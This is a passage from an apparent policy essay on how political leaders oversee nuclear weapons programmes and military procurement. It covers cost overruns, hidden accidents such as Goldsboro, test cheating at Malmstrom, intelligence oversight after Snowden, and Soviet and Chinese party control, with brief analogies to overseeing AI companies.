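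The Savannah River plant will occupy the shell of a failed project. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium from weapons, and the Energy Department chose to turn America's share into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel for power stations. When construction of the MOX factory began in 2007, the department expected it to cost $4.8 billion. By 2016 the department expected it to cost $17 billion and be finished in 2048. The Obama administration proposed stopping work in 2014, because diluting and burying the plutonium would cost less than half as much, but South Carolina's members of Congress kept the project funded. The Trump administration cancelled it in October 2018, after the government had spent more than $5 billion.

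The MOX plant was probably easier to cancel than Sentinel, because the department had a cheaper method ready and no general had to give up a weapon. Cancelling it still took more than four years.

### Who checks the bill

The trouble extends well beyond nuclear weapons. In November 2026 the Pentagon failed its annual audit for the ninth year running, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). It keeps its accounts on 149 systems, some running on fifty-year-old code. Officials said 14 of its 25 reporting units had passed, covering 56 per cent of its assets. UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year* reports that only 12 units have passed so far and that the Pentagon expects to reach 56 per cent of assets by February 2027.

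Auditors could not approve the accounts of Pentagon units that hold some $2 trillion of assets. The headline of Truthdig's *Pentagon Fails 9th Straight Audit, Can't Account for $2 Trillion* overstates this finding, which does not show that the money has vanished. But it does mean that leaders deciding between weapons often lack reliable records of what the department owns and owes. The Pentagon now uses AI tools from Palantir and xAI to match records and prepare documents. This may raise p, though both companies also sell to the department whose books they are helping to check.

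A clean audit would not prevent another overrun like Sentinel's, because accounts can accurately record a wasteful purchase. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) makes the related point that waste in weapons buying is less about overpriced parts than about billions of dollars lost across the whole system.

Fewer companies now compete for the work. In 2022 the Pentagon counted five main aerospace and defence contractors, down from 51 in the 1990s. The best evidence is mixed on whether this raised prices, as economists would expect it to. Rodrigo Carril and Mark Duggan's *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (2020) found that the mergers of the 1990s led to more contracts awarded without competition and more that reimbursed contractors' costs, but to no significant increase in what large weapons cost. Carril and Duggan suggest that the government can resist higher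 prices because it is often the only customer.

That result is only moderately reassuring. It compares costs before and after mergers, so it doesn't show whether the weapons were worth buying or how much companies influence what the government decides to buy. Defence companies spend well over $100 million a year on lobbying for that influence. Researchers have struggled to show how much that money achieves, because companies mostly lobby politicians who already agree with them.

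### Military AI

The Pentagon's 2026 budget request was the first to list autonomy separately. It included $13.4 billion for autonomy, about a fifth of what the government budgeted for nuclear forces in 2025. About $9.4 billion of that was for flying drones, so the total is a poor measure of AI spending. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. These were "other transactions", which are exempt from most of the usual procurement rules.

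Military AI spending is not yet much like the nuclear programme. AI companies train their main models with their own or investors' money and sell most of the results to civilians, so shareholders pay if training costs more than expected. These companies can also survive losing a Pentagon contract, whereas a maker of intercontinental missiles has almost no other buyers for them. A merged, publicly financed project of the kind Aschenbrenner predicted would remove both protections. It would need to pay for research whose cost nobody could know in advance, and governments have used cost reimbursement for that kind of work.

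Kevin Frazier, a law professor, thinks the danger comes earlier. His *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex* (2024) responds to the national security memorandum on AI in which President Biden told agencies to adopt the technology faster. Frazier argues that faster buying favours the few companies that already have leading models, because smaller ones can't catch up in time. Google's Gemini model had cost upwards of $100 million to train, and training costs were multiplying by perhaps 2.4 each year. The government then comes to rely on those few suppliers, much as it relies on Boeing, one of only three companies competing to launch its security satellites. Frazier also points out that Biden praised the national security agencies' record with new technology in the memorandum but left out the waste and near-disasters of the nuclear arms race.

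Frazier wants agencies to spread contracts among more companies, seek de-escalation with China, and use only thoroughly tested models, even if they are slightly less advanced. The testing proposal is the easiest to defend, but his case for competition needs qualifying in light of nuclear history. Competition among companies for one contract can lower its price, but when the Army and Air Force each wanted their own missile, the country bought both. Several AI companies could likewise persuade several agencies to buy overlapping systems, and all of them would benefit from a larger total budget.

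The Pentagon is already creating a new buyer of drones, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in September 2026 that it would run the military's scattered drone programmes, with some of the powers of an armed service. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum under which the command would begin operating by 1 October 2027. Officials were to discuss its purchasing powers with Congress by the end of 2026. According to the memorandum, if Congress passes no law, the defence secretary can delegate the powers he already has. A single command might end duplication between the services, but it might also become another organisation with its own suppliers and reasons to want more drones. Congress would have less say over the command if it were built on delegated powers.

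There is still a strong argument for buying weapons faster. Hegseth argues that cheap, mass-produced drones can defeat expensive weapons, and a drone that takes ten years to buy will be useless when it arrives. Slow procurement has not been careful, either. Sentinel spent four years in development before the Pentagon learned what its silos would cost. But promises of speed have not helped much so far. The average time to deliver a new capability rose again in 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines* (2026).

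GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) recommends requiring mature technologies so that programmes can deliver quickly. That requirement suits drones that already fly well but is poorly suited to the most advanced AI models, whose makers are still discovering what they can do. Even people who want speed therefore have some reason to share Frazier's preference for older, better-tested models.

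### Waste, obedience and speed

An oversized budget is weak evidence that leaders have lost control. Presidents and Congress approved Sentinel repeatedly, and members of Congress who wanted jobs at Savannah River got them from the MOX plant. In such cases the waste comes from what leaders ordered, or from leaders wanting different things. The pit programme is better evidence of weak control, because neither Congress nor the department knew what meeting the target would cost.

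Waste can also slow a race, depending on whether the money produces usable weapons. Money and engineers tied up in a late missile are unavailable for other weapons, and Sentinel's four-year delay gave Russia and China nothing new to match. Someone worried about race risk might even welcome a slow, wasteful AI programme. But the wasteful spending of the 1950s and 1960s did produce weapons, and a Soviet planner who saw 31,000 warheads had no reason to discount the surplus ones. Delay can also make leaders cut corners later or keep ageing systems running too long.

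The same national security establishment could also work quickly. The Manhattan Project tested a bomb in July 1945, less than three years after General Leslie Groves took charge, at a cost of about $2 billion. Groves was fast partly because he accepted waste. Nobody knew which method of making bomb material would work, so he built huge plants for several at once rather than save money by choosing one that might fail.

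The Navy's Polaris programme began in late 1956, and its first submarine went on patrol in November 1960, about three years ahead of the original plan. The programme had one clear task and the country's highest priority. It was also famous for its managers' computerised planning charts. Harvey Sapolsky, who wrote the standard history in 1972, found that the charts were of little use in managing the work but impressed outsiders enough to keep them from interfering. Polaris may have moved quickly partly because its managers avoided the kind of oversight that political control requires.

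The Navy met its deadline for Polaris, but the rush also left faults, and for several years the weapon might not have worked. In the mid-1960s engineers found that a safety device in the warhead was corroding and that a large share of the warheads would probably have failed to explode.

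## Secrecy: how overseers learn of accidents, failures and abuses

The Polaris warheads had been at sea for several years before engineers found the corrosion. Bad news travels slowly in any large organisation, and secrecy slows it further. An officer who admits a mistake may lose a promotion to a colleague who hid one. Few outsiders have the clearance to look, so an officer who hides a mistake can reasonably expect nobody to find out, and anyone who tells the public risks prison.

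Even if nobody lies, a little reluctance at each level of an organisation can keep most reports of problems from reaching the top. If reports must go through five levels and each level passes on 80 per cent of them, only about a third reach the top. In 1989 staff at the Sandia laboratory drafted a letter about an unsafe warhead for their president, Irwin Welber, to send to the under-secretary of energy. By a colleague's account, Welber softened the wording and sent it to a less senior official instead, to stay on good terms with the office he reported to. He got no reply.

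### Two theories of accidents

Scholars disagree about whether good management can overcome such problems. High-reliability theory grew out of studies of organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Its proponents credit leaders who put safety first, back-up systems, constant training and a habit of learning from mistakes. They also want people close to a danger to have the authority to act. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes a summary of their view, which says that well-designed organisations can "compensate for well-known human frailties".

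The sociologist Charles Perrow was much gloomier. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he examined Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania power station where a reactor partly melted in 1979, and blamed the system rather than its operators. He thought serious accidents were bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. He also thought the remedies conflicted, because complexity requires letting people on the spot improvise and tight coupling requires strict central orders.

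In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons. He found many close calls in the archives, even though the Air Force had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, all of which should have favoured high-reliability theory. On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, operators at a New Jersey radar mistook a training tape for a real attack and told air-defence headquarters that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa.

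Sagan's best example of a back-up that added danger comes from Thule, in Greenland, where the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling over an early-warning radar. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. On 21 January 1968 one of these bombers crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs aboard. Their conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion might have cut off headquarters' contact with both the radar and the bomber, just as a Soviet attack would.

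Back-ups give the promised protection only if they fail independently. *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, a report to Congress by the physicists Drell, Foster and Townes (1990), explains how modern warheads use them. Two switches called strong links keep stray electricity away from the parts that set off the bomb. Each should fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand, so if they fail independently, both should fail in fewer than one in a million. But if one accident in 10,000 could defeat both switches at once, the real risk would be about a hundred times higher. The designers therefore added a weak link, a part the bomb needs to explode, which heat or crushing will ruin before the strong links fail.

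Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. In *Limits of safety* (1995), a summary of his research, he also argues that members of an organisation have narrow interests of their own, which limit what it learns from accidents. Todd La Porte, a leading high-reliability theorist, replied that he and his colleagues had never claimed that any organisation could be perfectly safe. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that both schools are incomplete. It says engineers need to analyse the whole system because the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk technology.

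There has never been an accidental nuclear explosion, which counts in favour of the high-reliability school. Sagan's point about learning is harder to answer, because the Air Force and the Pentagon often had the warning they needed but did not act on it for years.

### Goldsboro

In August 1958 an officer assured President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental explosion in the new sealed weapons "approaches zero". These weapons kept the nuclear core permanently inside. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes the briefing. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two sealed bombs, each of about four megatons.

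As the aircraft twisted apart, cords running to the cockpit pulled the safety pins out of one bomb. The bomb then behaved much as it would have in war. Its generator supplied power, its parachute opened, its timer ran, its batteries came on, and when it hit the ground it sent the signal to fire. Only a cockpit-controlled switch, still set to "safe", prevented the explosion. The second bomb fell without a parachute and never completed the sequence. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside.

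Sandia's engineers worked this out within weeks. They also knew that the switch was unreliable. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes a film made for the laboratory's own staff, in which engineers mention some thirty other incidents where the same type of switch had operated by accident. General Power of Strategic Air Command had complained about the cords in 1959, and a programme to remove them had begun before the crash.

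McNamara was describing the danger to other officials by January 1963. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* reports that Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, reviewed the Goldsboro accident in 1969 and concluded that the bomb had not been safe enough for bombers on airborne alert. The Pentagon had ended those flights by then, but only after the Thule crash, seven years after Goldsboro. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the military told the public for years that the bombs had never been in danger of exploding. The laboratory had made its assessment almost immediately after the accident, but Jones's memorandum became public only in 2013, 52 years after Goldsboro, when the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act.

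### Sixteen years to ground a warhead

Thule and an earlier crash at Palomares in Spain led officials in 1968 to set a stricter standard, under which the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion could be no more than one in a million. By 1972 Sandia had designed the strong and weak links to meet it, but thousands of older weapons had neither. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI developers are using talk of a race to discard safety thresholds like the 1968 standard.

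Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's head of weapon development in 1973, read the accident reports and decided that a disaster was only a matter of time. In 1974 his superior, Glenn Fowler, signed a letter to the government saying that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be refitted or retired. According to the National Security Archive (2022), which draws on a history by William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission responded mostly with "delaying actions". Sandia's engineers began carrying around a board of burnt and crushed weapon parts to show what a fire could do. The display infuriated some senior officials, who saw it as an attack on their management.

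One of the least safe weapons was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers on alert. A fire during an engine-start drill might have scattered plutonium or caused a nuclear explosion. In September 1980 a bomber carrying these missiles burned for hours at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but the wind happened to blow the flames away from them. The missiles stayed on alert for nearly ten more years.

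Peurifoy and his colleagues found help outside the normal chain of command. In 1989 Senator John Glenn happened to visit Sandia, heard a briefing from Peurifoy and took the matter to the energy secretary. In May 1990 *The Washington Post* published the story. The same day, officials told a Senate committee that all the weapons were safe, but the heads of the three weapons laboratories contradicted them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). On 8 June Defence Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert. By then the engineers had briefed more than 5,000 people, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019), a campaign group.

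The officials who delayed had some reason to, since refitting old weapons cost money, they expected replacements, and one laboratory director put the chance of an accident with the missiles far below one in a hundred. But even in 1990 only about half the stockpile had the modern links, according to Drell and colleagues. By 1995 the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* described the panel's main concerns as mostly resolved, partly because the government had retired many weapons after the Cold War.

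### Perfect scores

On 29 August 2007 airmen at Minot, North Dakota, loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 that was to take them to Barksdale, Louisiana, for disposal. Six of them, all under one wing, still had nuclear warheads. The bomber stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require. A navigator inspected only the missiles under the other wing before the bomber flew to Barksdale the next day. It stood there for hours more until an airman noticed the warheads, about 36 hours after Minot had lost track of them. Several people should have caught the mistake earlier, but each apparently trusted that someone else had already checked.

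Anonymous officers gave the story to *Military Times*, which published it on 5 September. The Air Force removed four commanders that autumn. In March 2008 the Pentagon discovered that it had also sent fuses for nuclear missiles, labelled as helicopter batteries, to Taiwan two years earlier. Defence Secretary Robert Gates then forced out the Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff.

Many people concluded that the Air Force had become too relaxed. StrategyPage's *There Is A Place Where Fanatics Are Appreciated* (2013) blames the end of Strategic Air Command in 1992 and recommends returning to that command's strict standards, under which a failed inspection could end a career. The site offers commentary with few sources, but it describes real trouble, including launch officers who slept with their bunker door open. The Air Force had already made inspections stricter.

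Three months after that article, the Air Force announced that missile officers at Malmstrom, in Montana, had been cheating on their monthly tests. Investigators had found test answers on officers' phones while looking into illegal drugs. The Air Force eventually suspended 92 officers, about half the base's launch crews. Officers needed 90 per cent to pass, but many believed that only 100 per cent would get them promoted. Deborah Lee James, the Air Force secretary, blamed a climate of fear created by the demand for perfection. The wing's commander resigned, and the Air Force removed nine other officers and made the test pass or fail.

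The cheating at Malmstrom is strong evidence against simply punishing errors more harshly. Commanders were supposed to use the tests to find out which crews needed help. Once careers depended on the scores, officers had a strong incentive to share the answers, and commanders could no longer learn much from the scores. An AI company that expects to lose a contract for every incident it reports would likewise have an incentive to report fewer.

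Inspectors found a similar problem at Y-12, the Tennessee plant that stores much of America's weapons-grade uranium. On 28 July 2012 three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences with bolt cutters and spent over two hours inside, painting slogans on the main uranium store. The Energy Department's inspector general found that cameras had been broken for months and that guards had grown used to false alarms. Some had heard the activists hammering and assumed it was maintenance. The department's own checks had missed these weaknesses. A few weeks after the break-in, a federal inspector found a copy of an upcoming security test, with the answers, in a guard's patrol car. The department replaced the guard company.

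### Spies and their overseers

Intelligence agencies are even harder to oversee, because even their successful operations leave nothing for outsiders to see. Until the mid-1970s, a few senior members of Congress oversaw them informally and often preferred not to know much.

In March 1971 burglars broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed its files to newspapers. The files led reporters to the bureau's fifteen-year campaign to disrupt political groups. In December 1974 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The next month the Senate set up an inquiry under Frank Church. His committee found that the CIA had opened more than 200,000 letters over twenty years and had plotted to kill Fidel Castro. It also revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and its predecessors had been copying Americans' international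 telegrams since 1945.

Congress then created permanent overseers. The Senate formed an intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977. A 1978 law set up a secret court to approve wiretaps aimed at foreign agents inside the country. A 1980 law required agencies to keep the committees informed of their activities, including failures.

The new system was an improvement, but it relied on agencies to report honestly on themselves. After the September 2001 attacks, the NSA began collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The secret court approved the programme in 2006 with limits on how analysts could search the records. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been breaking those limits from the start. Nearly nine in ten phone numbers on one watch list had not met the court's standard. The judge tightened the rules, but the public was not told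 about any of this.

Some members of Congress objected to the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records but could not say why in public, because the programme was secret. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew this was false but could not correct it without revealing secrets. In June Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a court order authorising the collection. *USA Today* had reported much of this in 2006, but without proof. In January 2014 a government review board found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Snowden was charged under the Espionage Act and stayed in Russia.

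The full facts about the CIA's secret prisons took longer to emerge. The agency began holding and brutally interrogating suspected terrorists in 2002, but told only a few congressional leaders. Its inspector general wrote a critical report in 2004, and *The Washington Post* revealed the prisons in 2005. The full Senate intelligence committee got its first briefing in September 2006, on the day President Bush acknowledged the programme. In December 2007 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The committee opened a full study in 2009.

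According to the study's summary, published in December 2014, the CIA had held at least 119 people, 26 of them wrongly by its own standards, and had misled the White House and Congress about the programme's results. The CIA accepted that it had managed the programme badly but maintained that detainees had provided useful intelligence. Most of the committee's Republicans dissented. The committee's staff had relied on documents and records of earlier interviews and had not questioned the officers themselves. During the dispute, CIA employees searched computers that the staff were using, and the agency's director later apologised. In 2015 Congress limited all government interrogators to the methods in an Army manual.

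### What each channel caught

| Problem | Who brought it into the open | Delay | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM-A missile | Engineers, a senator, the press | 16 years after the Fowler letter | Missile off alert |
| Minot flight | An airman, then the press | 36 hours; public within a week | Dismissals, stricter inspections |
| Malmstrom cheating | Drug investigators | Unknown, probably years | New tests, dismissals |
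| Y-12 security | Protesters | Discovered the same night | New guard company |
| FBI campaign | Burglars, the press | 15 years | Permanent oversight |
| Phone records | A contractor, the press | 12 years for proof | Bulk collection ended |
| CIA prisons | The press, then a Senate study | 12 years for the full account | Limits on interrogation |

In most of these cases, people inside the agency knew first but lacked a way to reach someone who could act. Inspectors general can read secret files, and they explained Y-12 and the CIA prisons well, but they report first to the head of the agency they are criticising. Auditors are best at examining spending, because it leaves records, as it did with Sentinel. They are less likely to find cheating on tests, which people rarely record.

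Legislators can demand documents and cut budgets, but they need to know what to ask for. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress, yet Wyden and his colleagues kept the NSA's collection of phone records secret, partly because a senator who revealed one secret might lose access to all the others. Secrecy also hindered lawsuits. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another NSA programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that the agency had spied on them. After Snowden's leaks, people suing over the phone records could prove that the agency had collected theirs, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled the collection unlawful.

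Journalists and the people who leaked to them had no power to change anything, but they repeatedly gave the official overseers a reason to act. In terms of the earlier condition, the engineers had raised p, the chance of detection, as early as 1974, but q, the chance of any consequence, stayed near zero until newspapers reported the story. Having several overseers also helps less than it seems if they all depend on the agency's own reports, just as two safety switches are little use when one fire can defeat both.

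### The case for keeping secrets

Secrecy also protects things worth protecting. Stevens worried that a disloyal insider could learn too much about how the weapons worked from the thorough manuals and training given to military personnel. He recommended cutting unnecessary details and giving the manuals to fewer people. Snowden took far more than the evidence about Americans' phone records, and journalists published some material about what most countries would consider legitimate spying on foreign governments. In December 1975 gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens. Officials blamed the climate created by the Church inquiry, though a magazine had already printed his name and nobody has shown that the committee played any part.

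Officials can also correct dangerous flaws without public scrutiny. During a safety review of a Polaris missile, they discovered that a knowledgeable sailor could tamper with its circuits and launch it. The Navy proposed a fix, but Richard Shay of the Atomic Energy Commission thought it inadequate. A senior Pentagon official agreed with him. The Navy had to spend millions on better equipment and procedures, and Shay got a pay rise. The public knew nothing about the flaw, and a leak could have shown a sailor how to launch the missile. But within the government, Shay worked for a separate agency, and his objection reached an official who could overrule the Navy.

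The same defence is weaker for Goldsboro, because by 2013 the bomb was long out of service and Jones's memorandum could hardly have helped an enemy. Officials also feared, according to a 1959 Sandia study, that public and diplomatic reactions to an accident might lead to a "disastrous curtailment" of military readiness. Whether to curtail readiness was a political question that voters and Congress were entitled to help decide.

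No nuclear weapon has ever accidentally produced a nuclear explosion. That record is impressive, but senior officials also used it in the 1970s to justify doing more studies instead of fixing the weapons. The Pentagon acknowledges 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a 9 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of getting through all 32 without one. Some of those bombs had no core inserted and could not have produced a nuclear explosion, which makes the record even weaker evidence of safety. The better evidence for the safety of today's weapons is that engineers burned, crushed and redesigned the parts.

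## Party control in the Soviet Union and China

Reporters, courts and individual members of Congress exposed most of the American failures. A ruling party tolerates few such outsiders, but it has more power over careers. Soviet and Chinese leaders could ruin a general overnight without having to justify it to a court or to voters, and the party both chose the generals and set their budgets. In Feaver's terms, punishment is more likely (q) and far harsher (C). Whether this gives the leaders better control depends on how much they can find out (p).

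The Soviet Communist Party placed political officers alongside military commanders to monitor the armed forces. These officers taught party doctrine and reported through a separate chain to the Central Committee, the party's governing body. The KGB, the security police, kept its own informers in the ranks. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, partly for weakening the political officers. Zhukov was the country's most famous soldier, but he did not resist. However, the political scientist Timothy Colton argued in 1979 that political officers were poor monitors, because their careers depended on the success of the units they watched and they usually sided with the commander.

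The Defence Council, chaired by the party leader, formally settled military policy, and the Military-Industrial Commission coordinated the ministries that designed and built weapons. Western scholars could see very little of how these bodies worked. Jones (1984) listed the obvious questions about the council, such as who belonged to it and how it made decisions, and admitted that nobody in the West really knew the answers.

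### More missiles than the forces ordered

After the Cold War, John Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull put such questions to former Soviet officials in interviews for the Pentagon. Their 1995 report, *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985*, became public with a commentary in Burr and Savranskaya's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). Hines's doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), is based on the same interviews and describes a Defence Council that met about three times a year and mostly approved what others had already agreed.

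By the mid-1970s Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, was too ill to govern. Power over defence passed to a few colleagues, above all Dmitry Ustinov, a civilian who had spent his career running the arms industry. Ustinov became defence minister in 1976. General Makhmut Gareev later said that the enemy had taken over the armed forces. The chief of the General Staff, the military's central planning body, was then the only professional soldier who normally sat on the Defence Council.

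Several officials told the interviewers that factories delivered more weapons than the forces had asked for. The director of one missile plant asked Ustinov to take a few dozen extra missiles. Ustinov wondered what he would do with them, but took them after the director asked how else he was to feed his workers. A missile-force analyst wrote that, according to 1979 studies, the force had ten times as many missiles in storage as it needed for alert duty. When Vitalii Kataev, who worked in the Central Committee's defence industry department, reported the waste to his superiors, they told him it was none of his concern.

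Soviet leaders found design bureaus as hard to refuse as factories. In July 1969 Brezhnev gathered 50 to 60 officials near Yalta to choose between two new missiles. Vladimir Chelomei's carried six warheads, while Mikhail Yangel's carried four but was better able to survive an attack, which mattered if the Soviet Union meant to strike back rather than strike first. Brezhnev asked Ustinov and a scientist to draft a compromise, and the country built both missiles. When an official took the decision to the country house of Marshal Andrei Grechko, then defence minister, for his signature, Grechko left by the back door and stayed away for hours.

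The party could overrule the General Staff. Vitalii Tsygichko, a military analyst, described early-1970s models of a European war in which using even 2 per cent of the available nuclear weapons halted all operations for two days. He said the General Staff accepted the findings, but the Central Committee rejected them and ordered the modernisation of nuclear weapons in Europe to continue.

Memory and grievance affect this testimony. Staff officers had a motive to blame industry, and Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had commissioned the interviews, apparently doubted that industry had determined the size of the missile force. Kataev is a better witness because he worked for the department he was criticising. Even so, Ustinov could not say no to a factory director, while in Washington McNamara refused the Air Force most of the missiles it wanted. The Soviet stockpile peaked at roughly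 40,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, well above the American peak.

### What Kataev's papers showed

Kataev also kept official documents and notes, which are now at Stanford University. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn’t*, used them to check what American intelligence had believed. In the late 1970s many in Washington feared that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of America's land-based missiles in a first strike. The fear depended on accuracy, which engineers measure by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. The chance that a warhead lands within a distance R of its target is roughly

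1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

Suppose a warhead has to land within 300 metres of a silo to destroy it. A warhead with a CEP of 250 metres, in the middle of the American estimates for the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s, would succeed 63 per cent of the time. Soviet flight tests showed a CEP of about 400 metres, which lowers the chance to 32 per cent. Sending two warheads raises these chances to 86 and 54 per cent respectively. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier.

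American analysts also thought Soviet silos were several times stronger than they actually were. In the early 1980s, they expected the Soviet Union to have about 10,000 warheads on land-based missiles by 1988, while Soviet plans called for 6,200 to 6,500. Podvig found nothing to suggest Moscow was aiming for a first strike. He attributes the build-up mainly to the inertia of the arms industry and the lack of any mechanism to restrain it. His explanation supports the interview evidence.

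Elsewhere, the documents cast doubt on the interviews. Ustinov's assistant recalled that both rival missiles were ready for production by mid-1969, but Podvig's table shows their development starting in 1970. A planned ceiling on warheads also suggests that the factories were not completely out of control. The cost of rebuilding silos limited how many missiles the forces could deploy, even as spare missiles accumulated in storage.

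### Secrets within the government

The Soviet military also kept secrets from Soviet civilian officials. During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, General Nikolai Ogarkov asked an American delegate not to discuss details of Soviet weapons in front of Soviet civilians, according to the journalist John Newhouse. A Soviet negotiator, in a transcript held by the National Security Archive, recalled that his side never gave a figure for its own nuclear arms and waited for the Americans to supply one. This had partly changed by 1979, when the second SALT treaty included agreed Soviet totals. But for years Soviet diplomats had negotiated over forces that their own military would not describe to them. The few men around Brezhnev could get the figures, so the military's secrecy weakened the foreign ministry far more than it weakened the party leadership.

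The biological weapons programme was a much bigger secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons and then expanded its work on them, much of it under Biopreparat, an agency that posed as a civilian drug maker. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat. Biopreparat's cover lasted until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. The American and British ambassadors protested in May 1990, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

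The party's leaders had authorised this programme, so its soldiers and scientists were not deceiving the party. The leaders hid it from others, including diplomats who defended Soviet compliance abroad. How much Mikhail Gorbachev knew before 1990 is disputed. Judged by political control, the programme succeeded, since tens of thousands of people carried out an illegal order and kept quiet about it for well over a decade. Pasechnik had no senator or newspaper to go to, so he could raise the alarm only by telling a rival government.

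### Perimeter

Only the Soviet Union's highest political leaders could decide to use nuclear weapons, according to Hines, whereas American presidents gave several commanders advance permission. Soviet leaders therefore had to worry that a sudden attack would kill everyone authorized to order retaliation. In response, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a set of command missiles that would fly over the country broadcasting launch orders to the rest of the force. Six were in service from 1984, according to Podvig.

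Witnesses disagree about whether people or sensors would have launched the command missiles. Engineers considered an automatic version, in which sensors would fire the missiles on detecting the light, shock or radiation of a nuclear attack. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist, told the interviewers that the Soviet Union had dropped this idea as too dangerous and unreliable. But Burr and Savranskaya note that several others said the automatic trigger was in place and that leaders would have switched it on only in a crisis. Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on the system, later said that leaders would activate it in a crisis, but that a few duty officers in a deep bunker would decide whether to launch if the sensors registered nuclear explosions and contact with the high command was lost.

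Yarynich's version is the most detailed, and if it is right, the Soviet Union did have a form of advance permission, held by officers far junior to an American theatre commander. Perimeter's one real advantage was that a leader who trusted it to retaliate after his death would feel less pressure to launch on a warning that might be false. But Moscow kept the system secret, so it could not deter an American attack.

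### Xi's commission

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belong to the Communist Party rather than to the state. A commander shares authority with a political commissar of similar rank, and a party committee makes the main decisions in each large unit. The Central Military Commission, normally about seven people, heads the PLA. The party and the state formally have separate commissions, but their members are almost the same and the party's holds the real power.

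The chairman of the Central Military Commission makes the final decision on everything, under what Chinese officials call the chairman responsibility system. The principle has been in the constitution since 1982, but Hu Jintao, chairman until 2012, left much of the work to the generals who served as his deputies. In January 2011 the PLA flew a new stealth fighter hours before Hu met the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, who came to believe that Hu had not known about the flight. Hu's successor, Xi Jinping, has insisted on using the chairman's powers in full. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that the system gives Xi alone the authority to launch nuclear weapons, much as the American president has. It adds that Beijing wants military AI that lets central leaders direct operations, and that none of the more than 9,000 PLA requests for AI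 projects in one study concerned nuclear decisions.

### The purges

Xi's purge of the high command began in the Rocket Force, which operates China's ballistic missiles, including the nuclear ones. Fakti.bg's *Purge in Beijing! China removes two of its top generals*, which draws on Reuters, describes the sudden replacement of the force's commanders in the summer of 2023. Li Shangfu, who had previously run the department that buys the PLA's equipment, lost his post as defence minister that October, a few months after taking it. In December the legislature expelled nine senior officers, including former Rocket Force commanders and people who had worked in procurement.

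The purge then reached the commission. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, one of its two vice-chairmen. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced that it was investigating the other, Zhang Youxia, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, according to *Zhang Youxia, top Chinese general purged after 'serious violations of law'* (Business Standard, 2026). Both men lost their seats on the state commission on 28 August (CNA, *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission*, 2026), and the party expelled them in September. Another 33 expulsions followed on 29 October, according to *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026).

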